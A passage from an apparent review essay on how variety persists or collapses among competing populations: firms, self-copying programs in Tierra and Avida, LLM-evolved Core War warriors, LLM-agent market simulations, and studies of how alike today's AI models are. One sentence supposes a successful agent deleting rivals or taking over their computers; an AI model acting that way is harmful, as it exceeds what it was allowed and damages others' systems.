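The two accounts are compatible, because Hannan and Freeman explain why different conditions support different forms of organisation, while DiMaggio and Powell explain why organisations under similar pressures become alike. They disagree more about how readily an existing organisation changes.

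Civil service reform spread among American cities through both regulation and imitation. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker found that between 1880 and 1935, cities adopted the reforms quickly in states that required them and gradually elsewhere. Where cities had a choice, characteristics such as size helped to predict which ones adopted early, but not which ones adopted later. The late adopters seem to have followed what had become normal practice rather than their own needs.

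Imitation can even spread a practice that gives no advantage. Suppose 1,024 agents each use a different bargaining method, none better than the others, and each has an even chance of making a profit each month. After ten months, an average of one agent will have made a profit every month by luck alone. If the other agents then copy its method, the other 1,023 methods disappear.

Alchian noticed that copying also produces new methods, because imitators make mistakes and some mistakes are profitable. Software agents, which can copy exactly, may lack this source of variety. Even without government rules, a large platform that accepted only one contract format, or a customer that insisted on one way of reporting work, could also make thousands of independent agents behave alike.

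## Self-copying and fighting computer programs

Since about 1990, researchers have studied small computer programs that compete, as firms do, but also copy themselves. The experimenter decides how to divide memory, running time and rewards among the programs, and can change one rule and rerun the experiment. This makes it easier than in markets or nature to see which rules keep a population varied.

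### Tierra and its parasites

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory held 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, the *ancestor*, which only copied itself. Once about 375 copies had filled most of the memory, the system began deleting programs, mainly old ones and those that made errors. Random changes to the instructions produced variation.

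The programs took turns to run, and if every turn was equally long, short programs had the advantage because they had fewer instructions to copy. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and could reproduce almost six times as fast as the ancestor. The RNA in Mills and colleagues' test tube had shrunk for much the same reason.

Tierra prevented programs from overwriting one another but let them run one another's instructions. A single mutation could make the ancestor miscalculate its own length and copy only its first 45 instructions. The resulting program lacked the copying procedure, so it ran the copying procedure of any complete program nearby. Ray called such programs parasites. Hosts with 79 instructions evolved that resisted this parasite, followed by a 51-instruction parasite that could live on the resistant hosts.

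Some hosts exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran such a host's copying procedure, the host kept control of the parasite's running time and used it to copy itself. These *hyper-parasites* drove the parasites extinct and left a community of close relatives. Later programs could copy themselves only next to similar programs, and 27-instruction cheaters evolved that exploited this cooperation.

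Ray also tested how parasites affected diversity. He switched off mutation and combined complete programs of 20 different lengths. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest remained. When he added the 45-instruction parasite to the same starting community, 16 lengths remained after 35 million instructions, including the parasite's. Parasites died off when hosts became scarce, which let the hosts recover. But Ray describes only one run of each, so chance may account for part of the difference.

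Cooperation can also support diversity. *Mutualism Promotes Diversity and Stability in a Simple Artificial Ecosystem* (Pachepsky, Taylor and Jones, 2002) describes a simulation in which many types persisted and new ones kept appearing when organisms could form mutually beneficial relationships. Without such relationships, one or a few types dominated from the start.

### Limits on novelty in Tierra

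Tierra produced new forms in bursts. In his longest runs, Ray gave each program running time in proportion to its length, so short programs had no automatic advantage. Programs of about 80 instructions dominated for at least 178 million executed instructions, and in one run for 1.44 billion. Programs of roughly 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them within one or two million executed instructions. Ray never saw much shorter or longer programs take over these communities, except in two where the dominant programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions and the community died out soon afterward.

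Copying errors probably limited how long the programs could become. Tierra usually changed one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At those rates, a program of 80 instructions makes a perfect copy at least 92% of the time, but a program of 1,400 does so only 25–57% of the time. Ray suggested that the longer programs in the two communities that died out could no longer reliably produce offspring like themselves.

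Tierra's simple environment may also have limited novelty. Memory and running time were the same everywhere, so a program that already copied itself efficiently could gain a further advantage mainly by exploiting other programs. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) called Tierra's dynamics "limited but interesting".

### Avida and rewards that run out

Avida is a later system in which programs earn energy by calculating logic functions, such as whether two inputs are both true, and use that energy to reproduce faster. In early experiments the rewards never ran out, however many programs claimed them. Chow's group instead used an arrangement from *Evolution of stable ecosystems in populations of digital organisms* (Cooper and Ofria, 2002), in which the reward for each function shrinks as programs use it up.

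In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004) rewarded programs for calculating any of nine functions, each with its own limited supply of reward. They kept 3,000 programs in a well-mixed world without parasites, and started each run with one type of program that could calculate none of the functions. They varied the supply about a million-fold and ran each setting 25 times.

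Diversity was greatest when supply was intermediate. At the lowest supply, calculating used more energy than the rewards provided, so programs lived on the basic energy they all received. At intermediate supply, the population split into several species, which Chow and colleagues defined as clusters of closely related programs. No run produced more than six. At the highest supply, the fastest-growing specialist dominated.

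Abundant rewards can reduce diversity. Suppose, as a simplified example, that each function yields 100 units of reward per round and no program can use more than ten. Twenty programs that calculate the same function get five units each, so a program that switches to a neglected function doubles its reward. If each function yields 1,000 units instead, all twenty programs get ten units each and switching gains nothing. The programs that calculate the easiest function and copy themselves fastest then outcompete the rest.

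In the community of six, one species used a single resource and another used five, but every species used at least one resource more heavily than the others did. Each could increase from small numbers when the other five were established, as Chesson's test for stable coexistence requires. The community had six species and nine limiting factors, which is well within Levin's bound.

Diversity collapsed at high supply partly because Chow and colleagues capped the population at 3,000 programs, which meant rewards could stay plentiful indefinitely. In an open market, agents could multiply until customers became scarce again, which might restore the advantage of serving neglected customers. A market with a cap on the number of agents but plenty of work would be closer to the experiment.

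A community can also keep its functional diversity while its species change. The BEACON Center describes an experiment from *Evolved digital ecosystems* (2013) in which researchers let Avida populations evolve for about 60,000 generations, recorded the species, and then let them evolve for as long again. The number of species and the resources they used stayed the same, but the species had changed drastically.

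### Copiers that arise from random code

Tierra and Avida began with a hand-written program. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues instead filled a simulated soup with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. They repeatedly joined two programs, ran them as one and split them again. The programs could rewrite themselves and their partners, and some came to copy themselves over their partners. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds.

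Takeover was slower when programs could interact only with near neighbours on a grid. In a population of n programs where any two can interact, a successful copier typically spreads to at least half of them in about log n rounds, while on a square grid the time grows with √n. For a million programs, log n (to base 2) is about 20 and √n is 1,000. The slower spread let several variants coexist and compete, but not always for long. On grids of programs written for the Z80, an old microprocessor, several early variants lived together until more robust copiers displaced them.

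Google's team published two follow-ups in 2026. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, challenged the earlier claim that copiers arise mostly through self-modification and interaction between programs. The interacting soup produced its first copier after about five million programs on average, while generating programs at random from a well-chosen mix of instructions produced one after about 94,000. But a copier can spread through the soup only if programs interact.

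The other follow-up, *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026), divided random Z80 programs among 32 regions and gave each region a different polynomial to calculate. Programs that calculated correctly got more chances to interact, but they still had to evolve their own way to copy themselves. The first copying method to dominate took up almost the whole program, so the number of solved tasks fell as that method spread. A compact method later replaced it and left room for calculation.

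The compact method would have spread even without the tasks, because mutations were less likely to break it, but the tasks made it spread considerably faster. The population converged on one way of copying, while different regions still rewarded different calculations. Similarly, AI agents might all use the same software to launch copies and still specialise in different work.

Populations that evolved in isolation on one of the hardest polynomials consistently failed to make progress. Solutions emerged reliably only when programs occasionally interacted with programs from other regions, in about 5% of pairings, so that solutions to easy tasks could become starting points for hard ones. Some contact between niches can therefore increase what a population can do without making the niches identical.

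### Fighting programs that a language model rewrites

The programs in Tierra and Avida changed through random mutation. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) instead used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to rewrite programs called *warriors*, which fight in Core War. In this 1984 game, programs share a memory of typically 8,000 cells and try to make one another crash. A warrior can scatter harmful instructions through the memory, search for opponents or make many copies of itself.

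Warriors score by surviving and by eliminating others. In a battle between N warriors, the game awards N points at a constant rate and splits them equally among those still running. If two warriors fight and one crashes halfway through, each earns half a point in the first half. The survivor earns one more point in the second half, so it finishes with 1.5 points and the other with 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues first had the model evolve a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. As a group, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written warriors, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9%. Most had therefore become too specialised against the opponent they evolved to fight.

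The main experiment had 96 independent runs, each starting with a different human-written warrior. In the first round, the model evolved a warrior to defeat the starting one. In each later round, it evolved a new warrior to do well against all the earlier champions together, while those champions stayed unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors that had played no part in their evolution. Champions from later rounds beat or tied a larger share of them. Champions from different runs also became more alike in how well they did against each opponent, but their code did not, as measured by a second model that turns each program's text into a list of numbers. Similarly, the woodpecker and the aye-aye both extract grubs from wood but use different body parts to do it.

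Part of the convergence may come from how it was measured. Two warriors that each beat 28% of opponents could have the same result against as few as 44% of them, but two that each beat 90% must have the same result against at least 80%. Improvement alone can therefore make two warriors' records more similar, even if one wins by scattering harmful instructions and the other by copying itself. The same language model also rewrote the programs in all 96 runs, so some of the similarity may come from how that model tends to write code rather than from Core War.

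Kumar and colleagues describe the convergence as weak. It did not appear in every run, only when they combined many runs. The differences also shrank ever more slowly. If they fall by a fixed amount each time the number of rounds doubles, ten such falls take about 1,000 rounds. Each run followed a single line of champions, whereas agents in a market would all adapt to one another at once.

There were 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles among the champions when new warriors had to face all previous champions than when they faced only the latest one. A warrior that needs to beat only "rock" can be "paper", even if "scissors" won an earlier round, but one that faces all three does better with a strategy that works reasonably well against each.

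In an open population, a cycle in which each type beats the next can keep several types alive, as it did among the three strains of *E. coli* on an undisturbed plate. If customers tested every new agent against a large archive of past rivals, they might get more reliable agents but remove this source of variety.

### Rules that preserved variety and rules that removed it

Diversity lasted best where a type's success reduced its rewards, as with Avida's exhaustible rewards, or where different places rewarded different work, as in the 32 regions. Parasites and mutual benefit could also preserve types, although Tierra's hyper-parasites reduced diversity by eliminating the parasites. Separating programs without giving them different work mostly delayed takeovers.

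Programs became alike when a single standard decided success and crowding did not change that standard. In Avida, when rewards were abundant, the standard was copying speed. In *Digital Red Queen*, it was performance against all earlier champions. Kumar and colleagues preserved variety during each round's search by keeping the best warrior of each behavioural kind, and the search did worse without this, although only one winner from each round entered the next contest.

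In all these experiments, the researchers' software enforced the rules. Agents without a central authority could still face rewards that run out, because customers need only so much of each service. But they would be less able to rely on protection against being overwritten, which Tierra gave its programs. If a successful agent could delete its rivals or take over their computers, it might displace even specialists whose work it could not do.

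## Language-model agents selected in simulated markets

In *Digital Red Queen*, a language model rewrote the competing programs but did not itself compete. Other researchers have applied selection to language-model agents themselves, usually by changing the agents' instructions but not the underlying model.

Pilgrim and colleagues built two simulated markets for arithmetic. Each market had twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each round, all of them received the same problem, which involved multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote.

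When an agent's balance fell below zero, its replacement got an altered copy of the system prompt used by one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round. The researchers ran each market ten times for 25 rounds. They also did ten neutral runs without payments, in which agents were removed and prompts were copied at random.

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral runs |
|---|---|---|---|
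| Correct answers, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founders with surviving descendants | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share at the end | 47% | 93% | 32% |

### Selection, luck and rewriting

The neutral runs show what copying and rewriting do without selection. Accuracy in these runs rose by 29 percentage points, possibly because the model that rewrites prompts tends to add detail and more detailed prompts make agents more careful. This rise was not statistically significant, but it was about half as large as the rise in the accuracy market, so rewriting may have caused part of the improvement there. Selection probably caused the rest, because accuracy ended significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral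 runs.

The evidence for selection is stronger in the token market, because accuracy fell there even though any bias in the rewriting seems to have pushed it up.

Lineages also disappeared faster in the token market. The token and neutral runs replaced almost the same number of agents, but on average only 1.3 founders had surviving descendants in the token runs, compared with 6.7 in the neutral runs. In eight of the ten token runs, the whole final population descended from one founder, which never happened in the neutral runs.

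This comparison may exaggerate the effect of selection. In both markets, only five agents could become parents at any moment, but in the neutral runs any agent could. When fewer agents can be parents, more lineages disappear by chance, even if the parents are no better than the rest.

### Why turnover differed

At the start, agents lost units about equally fast in the two markets. An agent in the accuracy market broke even if it got 80% of its answers right, so one that got 37% right lost 215 units a round on average. An agent in the token market broke even at 100 tokens per answer, so one that wrote 309 lost 209 units a round. At that rate, either agent would go bankrupt in about five rounds.

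By the end, the average agent in the accuracy market earned about 70 units a round, so bankruptcies had become rare. The average agent in the token market still wrote 160 tokens and lost 60 units a round, so agents kept going bankrupt and the most profitable ones kept leaving descendants.

Slow turnover helps explain why more lineages survived in the accuracy market. That market replaced only about 18 agents per run, compared with about 50 in the token market. If the replacements had been random, about ten founders would still have had descendants. Only five did, so selection for accuracy also removed lineages. That selection largely stopped once the remaining agents were profitable.

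An agent needed only some profit to survive, not the highest profit, as Alchian said of firms. Selection would probably continue for longer in the hypothetical economy of self-copying agents, because profitable agents would buy more copies of themselves and take customers from one another. An agent with 94% accuracy could then lose to one with 99%.

### Why each market produced its own type

Claude Sonnet 4.6 got more problems right when it wrote out its working. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. Prompts in the accuracy market came to include instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while some in the token market included "Silence is mandatory".

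Agents from either market would typically go bankrupt in the third round of the other. The average agent from the accuracy market used 443 tokens per answer and would lose 343 units a round in the token market. The average agent from the token market was 10% accurate and would lose 350 units a round in the accuracy market.

The token market stopped rewarding right answers, though it did not favor wrong ones, and selection for low cost then removed the written working that had made answers right. Spiegelman's RNA lost its genes for much the same reason, but a loss of accuracy would matter to customers. No agent planned this, because the agents had no memory and neither they nor the model that rewrote the prompts had access to the payment rules. Pilgrim and colleagues note that most real AI systems limit or charge for tokens, and that in some fields customers cannot or do not check the answers.

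Checking even some of the work might preserve accuracy. If a market imposed the fine for wrong answers and also charged for tokens, an agent with 94% accuracy and 443 tokens per answer would profit as long as each token cost less than about 0.16 units. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test such a market.

The experiment is weaker evidence about whether several types could coexist in one market. Every agent received every problem, and its pay did not depend on how many others worked the same way. Being rare therefore gave a type no advantage, and there were no neglected customers to serve. Under these conditions, the theory of competitive exclusion predicts that the most profitable type will take over.

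### Competition that produces specialists

Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, reports that competition alone is enough to make learners specialise. The learners are simple statistical programs, not language models. Eight learners forecast data such as commodity prices, weather or taxi trips. The data switch among four to six *regimes*, such as rising, falling, stable or volatile prices. In each of 500 rounds, every learner picks one of five forecasting methods for the current regime, and the learner with the best result wins.

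Only the winner learns from the round. It raises its estimate of the method it used in that regime, and also its *affinity* for the regime, a number that records where it has been winning. Li measures specialisation from these affinities:

SI = 1 − H/ln R,

where H is the entropy of a learner's affinities and R is the number of regimes. The index is 0 if a learner has equal affinity for every regime and 1 if all its affinity is for one.

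The average index was 0.75 in the main experiments, but the rules directly favoured specialists. When the current regime was a learner's favourite, the program multiplied its result by 1 + 0.3 × affinity. A learner with an affinity of 0.9 therefore got a 27% bonus and could beat an unspecialised rival even if its result before the bonus was 20% worse.

Without the bonus, the index averaged 0.33, compared with 0.13 for learners that chose methods at random. With four regimes, 0.33 corresponds to an affinity of about 70% for one regime and 10% for each of the others. Li argues that this remaining specialisation comes from competition alone.

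The learning rule still builds in part of the result. Only the winner of a round learns from it, getting better at choosing methods for that regime and becoming more likely to win there again. These increasing returns might disappear in a market where losers could copy the winner's method, as agents can copy prompts. Li also defined the regimes and chose methods that suited different ones, so the niches existed before the competition began.

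Another problem with the index is that it measures how narrow each learner is, not whether the learners differ from one another. Eight learners that all specialised in volatile prices would each score 1. Li acknowledges this for the case in which one regime dominates. The problem might affect the air-quality data, which had the highest index without the bonus (0.50). If the air is clean on most days, even a learner that wins at random will get most of its wins on clean days.

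The methods that learners used are better evidence of a division of labour. On average, 87% of the available methods had at least one learner that relied on them substantially. The mixed populations also forecast 26.5% better than populations in which every learner always used the single best method. But Li did not compare the mixed populations with a generalist that switched to the best method for each regime. If switching carries no penalty, copies of such a generalist could handle every regime. Because no learner could die or multiply, the experiments show how competitors might come to differ, but not whether the differences would survive selection.

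In *CompEvo*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train competing language-model agents to forecast from news. The agents keep different strategies, but the training builds in this diversity by penalising agents whose strategies are similar and by reducing the influence of weak agents without removing them.

### Hundreds of users who copy success

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated a larger population in which rivals did affect one another's earnings. Each of 512 users had an assistant based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini, with either a collective or a selfish attitude, which gave six types. For each type, the model had written 512 strategies in advance and turned them into code.

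The assistants played three games, in groups of four or 64:

- In the public goods game, the program doubles all contributions and shares them equally, so each player does best by letting others pay.
- In the collective risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half the group contributes.
- In the common pool game, players harvest a shared stock that regrows only if enough of it remains.

After each generation, every user looked at one random peer and copied that peer's model and attitude with probability

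1/(1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is the peer's payoff minus the user's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. The main experiments used β = 1, which makes selection fairly weak. A user copied an equally successful peer half the time, and one whose payoff was 0.2 higher 55% of the time. A small rate of random change reintroduced lost types. The table shows average shares near the end of 2,000 generations, over 100 runs, and the effective number of types that those shares imply. Welfare is on a scale from the lowest possible total payoff to the highest.

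| Game | Group size | Most common type | Its share | Effective number (out of 6) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | Gemini, selfish | 27% | 5.5 | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | GPT, selfish | 65% | 3.0 | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | GPT, selfish | 38% | 4.5 | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | GPT, selfish | 80% | 2.2 | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | Gemini, collective | 43% | 3.4 | 91% |
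| Common pool | 64 | Claude, selfish | 38% | 4.7 | 15% |

Selfish types prevailed in all the large groups. Small groups helped collective types in the public goods and common pool games, probably because some groups consisted entirely of cooperative assistants and earned enough to attract imitators. More variety did not always come with higher welfare, since large groups in the common pool game kept more types than small ones but had far lower welfare.

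An average over many runs can show a mixture of types even if a single type took over each run. If GPT had taken over half the runs and Claude the other half, for example, the average would show an even split. The reported margins of error suggest that this did not generally happen. In the collective risk game with groups of four, selfish GPT assistants had an average share of 38%. If every run had ended with a single type, the standard error of that figure would have been about five percentage points, but Willis and colleagues report two.

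Variety persisted partly because random changes gave two or three of the 512 users a new model or attitude each generation, so no type could disappear for good. Weak selection also helped preserve it. When Willis and colleagues raised the selection strength, β, to 4, selfish GPT assistants reached 86% in the public goods game and 93% in the collective risk game with large groups. In the common pool game with groups of four, selfish Gemini assistants reached 87%. Much of the variety would therefore disappear if people responded more strongly to differences in payoff.

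Even if one type took over, many strategies would remain, because users who copied a type drew a new strategy from that type's stock. In the public goods game, though, each model's selfish strategies differed from one another only about half as much as its collective ones did. As selfish types spread in that game, the variety of behaviour within types also shrank.

### The same rules with different models

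Earlier work found that the underlying model affects what selection produces. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of twelve agents play a game in which one player gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. The richer half survived each generation, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after seeing the survivors' strategies.

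Under identical rules, average wealth over ten generations rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little among those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell slightly among those based on GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the difference in outcomes matters more than the ranking.

Populations of the same model could also diverge. Cooperation grew in three of the five Claude runs, where agents gave away 50–54% of their resources on average in the first generation. It failed in the other two, where they started at 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation collapses when initial giving is below some threshold. If so, separate markets could settle on different behaviour even if all their agents ran on the same model, as can happen under increasing returns.

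Every agent in a run used the same model, so the experiment cannot show which model would displace the others in a mixed population. Selection may also not be the only cause of the changes. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The populations could therefore have diverged because of how each model tends to write strategies. Pilgrim and colleagues designed their neutral runs to detect this kind of bias.

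### Agents with less fixed tasks

Arithmetic and simple games offer few ways to succeed, so they may underestimate how many types of agent could coexist. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulated a labour market in which agents based on different models bid for work. The two most successful models each took about 15% of the market. GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share by underbidding its rivals, while Gemini-2.5 spent 13% of its rounds on training to build a reputation. A market that rewards both low prices and reputation can apparently support different strategies, at least for a while.

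*TerraLingua* (2026) places agents in a grid world where they gather food, steal or share energy, leave written notes, reproduce and die. Offspring inherit their parent's personality traits with random changes. Some populations divided labour among their members, and the notes formed branching families as agents revised and combined them. Here too, the programmers set the rules for how traits vary and which agents survive, but they did not prescribe the content of the notes.

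*OpenLife* (2026) let agents try to earn money in the real world. Each started with $600, and none earned enough to keep going. The researchers then gave the agents an allowance of $15 a day. The agents became more distinct over time and took on different social roles, but the allowance meant that these differences did not have to be profitable.

Agents can also become alike without any selection. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports 15 open-ended simulations in which language models interacted for hundreds of rounds. Their output quickly narrowed to a small range of meanings and was less varied than Reddit discussions of the same topics and length. A market might therefore have to reward differences just to offset the models' tendency to converge.

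In most of these experiments, the underlying models stay fixed while prompts, strategies or traits change. A new prompt can make Claude Sonnet 4.6 write less, but it cannot make careful arithmetic take as few tokens as a guess. A newly trained model might be able to do careful arithmetic with that few tokens, and accuracy would then be less likely to fall in a market that charges for tokens. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models as organisms, which reproduce when developers fine-tune them, train new models on their output or build the next generation from them. Selection among such models takes months rather than rounds, and a population of twenty prompts on one model cannot show how many models would survive.

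## The sameness of today's AI models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies already compete, each training its own models and keeping many of its methods secret. If these models still behave alike, a world with many developers may have less variety than one would expect from their number.

### Answers to open questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) chose 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 responses to each from 25 models. To compare two responses, they used another model to turn each into a list of numbers. The *cosine similarity* of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common.

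When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models produced the same motto word for word. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

Part of this similarity comes from the request. A metaphor about time as a river and one about time as a thief express different ideas, but both are short English sentences about time. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed responses from 43 of Jiang and colleagues' models. Pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. A similarity of 0.75 between rival models therefore does not show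 that they had the same idea. Some sameness remains, however, because same-request pairs in general exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 other models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the responses mentioned a river. Among responses that offered only one metaphor, the effective number of different comparisons was 1.86. But time drew some of the least varied metaphors of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since Heraclitus. We need human answers to the same requests to learn whether models are more uniform than people.

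*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared human answers to 390 requests in 13 languages, about three per request, with answers from 23 *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. The average similarity was 0.657 between answers from two people, 0.750 between answers from two different models and 0.857 between two answers from the same model. Switching to another model therefore adds some variety, but less than asking another person. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models.

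The models' answers were also about four times as long as the people's. Davey and colleagues showed that length did not explain why one model's repeated answers were similar, but they did not run the same check on the similarity between answers from different models.

In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) used 120 web documents in which readers had highlighted sentences for their own purposes, without instructions. They asked 18 models from 11 companies to rank the sentences by importance, then compared equal numbers of sentences chosen by each reader and model, which was 14 in a typical document of 70 sentences. Two readers had about 4.1 of these in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7.

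Two readers or two models will choose some of the same sentences only because both favour sentences of a certain length or position. When this overlap is subtracted, the remaining overlap was 4% of the chosen sentences for two readers, 9% for the median pair of models, and 20% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. It was 6% for pairs of models from 2024 and 18% for pairs from 2026, although Nakayashiki and Watanabe could not separate the effect of a model's newness from that of its size.

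The measured gap between models and readers is probably too large. All the models had the same instruction, while one reader may have wanted a quotation and another a fact. Nakayashiki and Watanabe also used each model's top-ranked sentences but a random selection of each reader's highlights. When they selected the models' sentences the same way as the readers' highlights, the gap between the GPT–Claude pair and the readers halved.

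### Mistakes in common

Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so shared mistakes are a better sign of similarity. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared mistakes in two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the wrong options. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

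Random guessing is a weak comparison because exam writers make some wrong answers more tempting than others, and people who get a question wrong also tend to choose those. Comparing pairs of models with each other is therefore more informative. In both collections, models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did accurate models, even those from different companies. In the collection of 71 models, coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation added more than 5.

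Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges, which had to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much independent evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges whose errors are unrelated. For these three, that is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. The table gives results on the same 400 pairs of answers.

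| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding weaker models made the group's errors more independent, but the three strongest models still had the most accurate majority vote.

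Labelling mistakes in the benchmark could produce much of this pattern. Suppose 3% of the reference labels are wrong, and three judges each make true errors on a separate, random 5% of the pairs. All three will nearly always be marked wrong on the mislabelled pairs. Their measured accuracy will be about 92%, and their errors will correlate at about 0.33 even though they share no weakness. Under the same assumptions, their errors would correlate at about 0.06 with those of a judge that is right 65% of the time, close to the 0.07 that Hossain and colleagues found between the strong models and the open-weight ones. This does not show that 3% of the labels are wrong, but the possibility makes high error correlations among very accurate models hard to interpret.

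Similar doubts apply to Chen (2026). *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. But a wrong answer in the key would also make every model appear to fail a problem.

Three older or less general comparisons give mixed results, showing that rival models can differ a good deal, depending on the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1–0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. Cautious forecasts can raise this correlation, though, because two forecasters who both say 50% are wrong by the same amount whatever happens. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared how far models deviated from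 a standard in 62 tasks. The weaker models' deviations had an average correlation of 0.90, but those of Claude and Gemini, the two best models, had a correlation of only 0.12. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), new models from OpenAI and Google rated how specific a text was, and their scores had a correlation of 0.61.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models grow alike because they all learn about the same world. A model's *representation* of an input is the set of numbers that encodes it inside the model. Two models can use different numbers and still place the same inputs close together.

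Huh and colleagues reported that vision and language models measure distances between items more and more alike as the models get larger. To compare two such models, we could give the vision model 1,000 photographs and the language model their captions. For each photograph, we list the ten others that the vision model places nearest to it, and for its caption, the ten others that the language model places nearest. If the models were unrelated, the two lists would share only 0.1 items on average. Huh and colleagues suggested that the models were approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's ideal reality.

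Some later evidence supports the convergence. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that separate groups had trained on English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. The models represented translated sentences in related ways, so models can become alike without being trained on the same text. In a family of smaller models, this similarity grew with the amount of training data.

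Others doubt the measurements or what they mean. Gröger and colleagues (2026) challenged the technical evidence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Their worry, as summarised in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), is that some of the alignment may come from chance correlations, which become more numerous as the space of possible correlations expands. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the link between better performance and greater similarity appears only when researchers compare nearest neighbours. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but argues that they cannot converge on reality, because reality is not itself a representation.

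Even if the hypothesis is correct, it is little help in predicting what models will do. Two models may understand something in the same way and use that understanding for opposite purposes, as a burglar and a locksmith may with a lock.

### Why rival models are alike

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists several possible causes of this sameness. Developers train their models to predict the next piece of text on overlapping collections of web pages, then adjust them in similar ways. Models may also learn from text that other models wrote. Competition could add to the sameness if developers all try to score well on the same benchmarks or please the same customers.

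Preference tuning, which rewards the kinds of answer people prefer, is often suspected of causing this sameness. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this by comparing four models at successive stages of training. The answers were already very similar after *instruction tuning*, in which a model learns from examples of requests and responses. The later stages, which included preference tuning, increased the similarity only slightly.

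Fortier and colleagues then looked for the sameness in base models, which have not been tuned to act as assistants. Given only the beginning of a metaphor about time, the base version of Llama 3.1 completed it in varied ways. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same opening, two other base models compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of cases. The tendency to repeat one metaphor apparently exists before assistant tuning, though the metaphor is not always the same across models.

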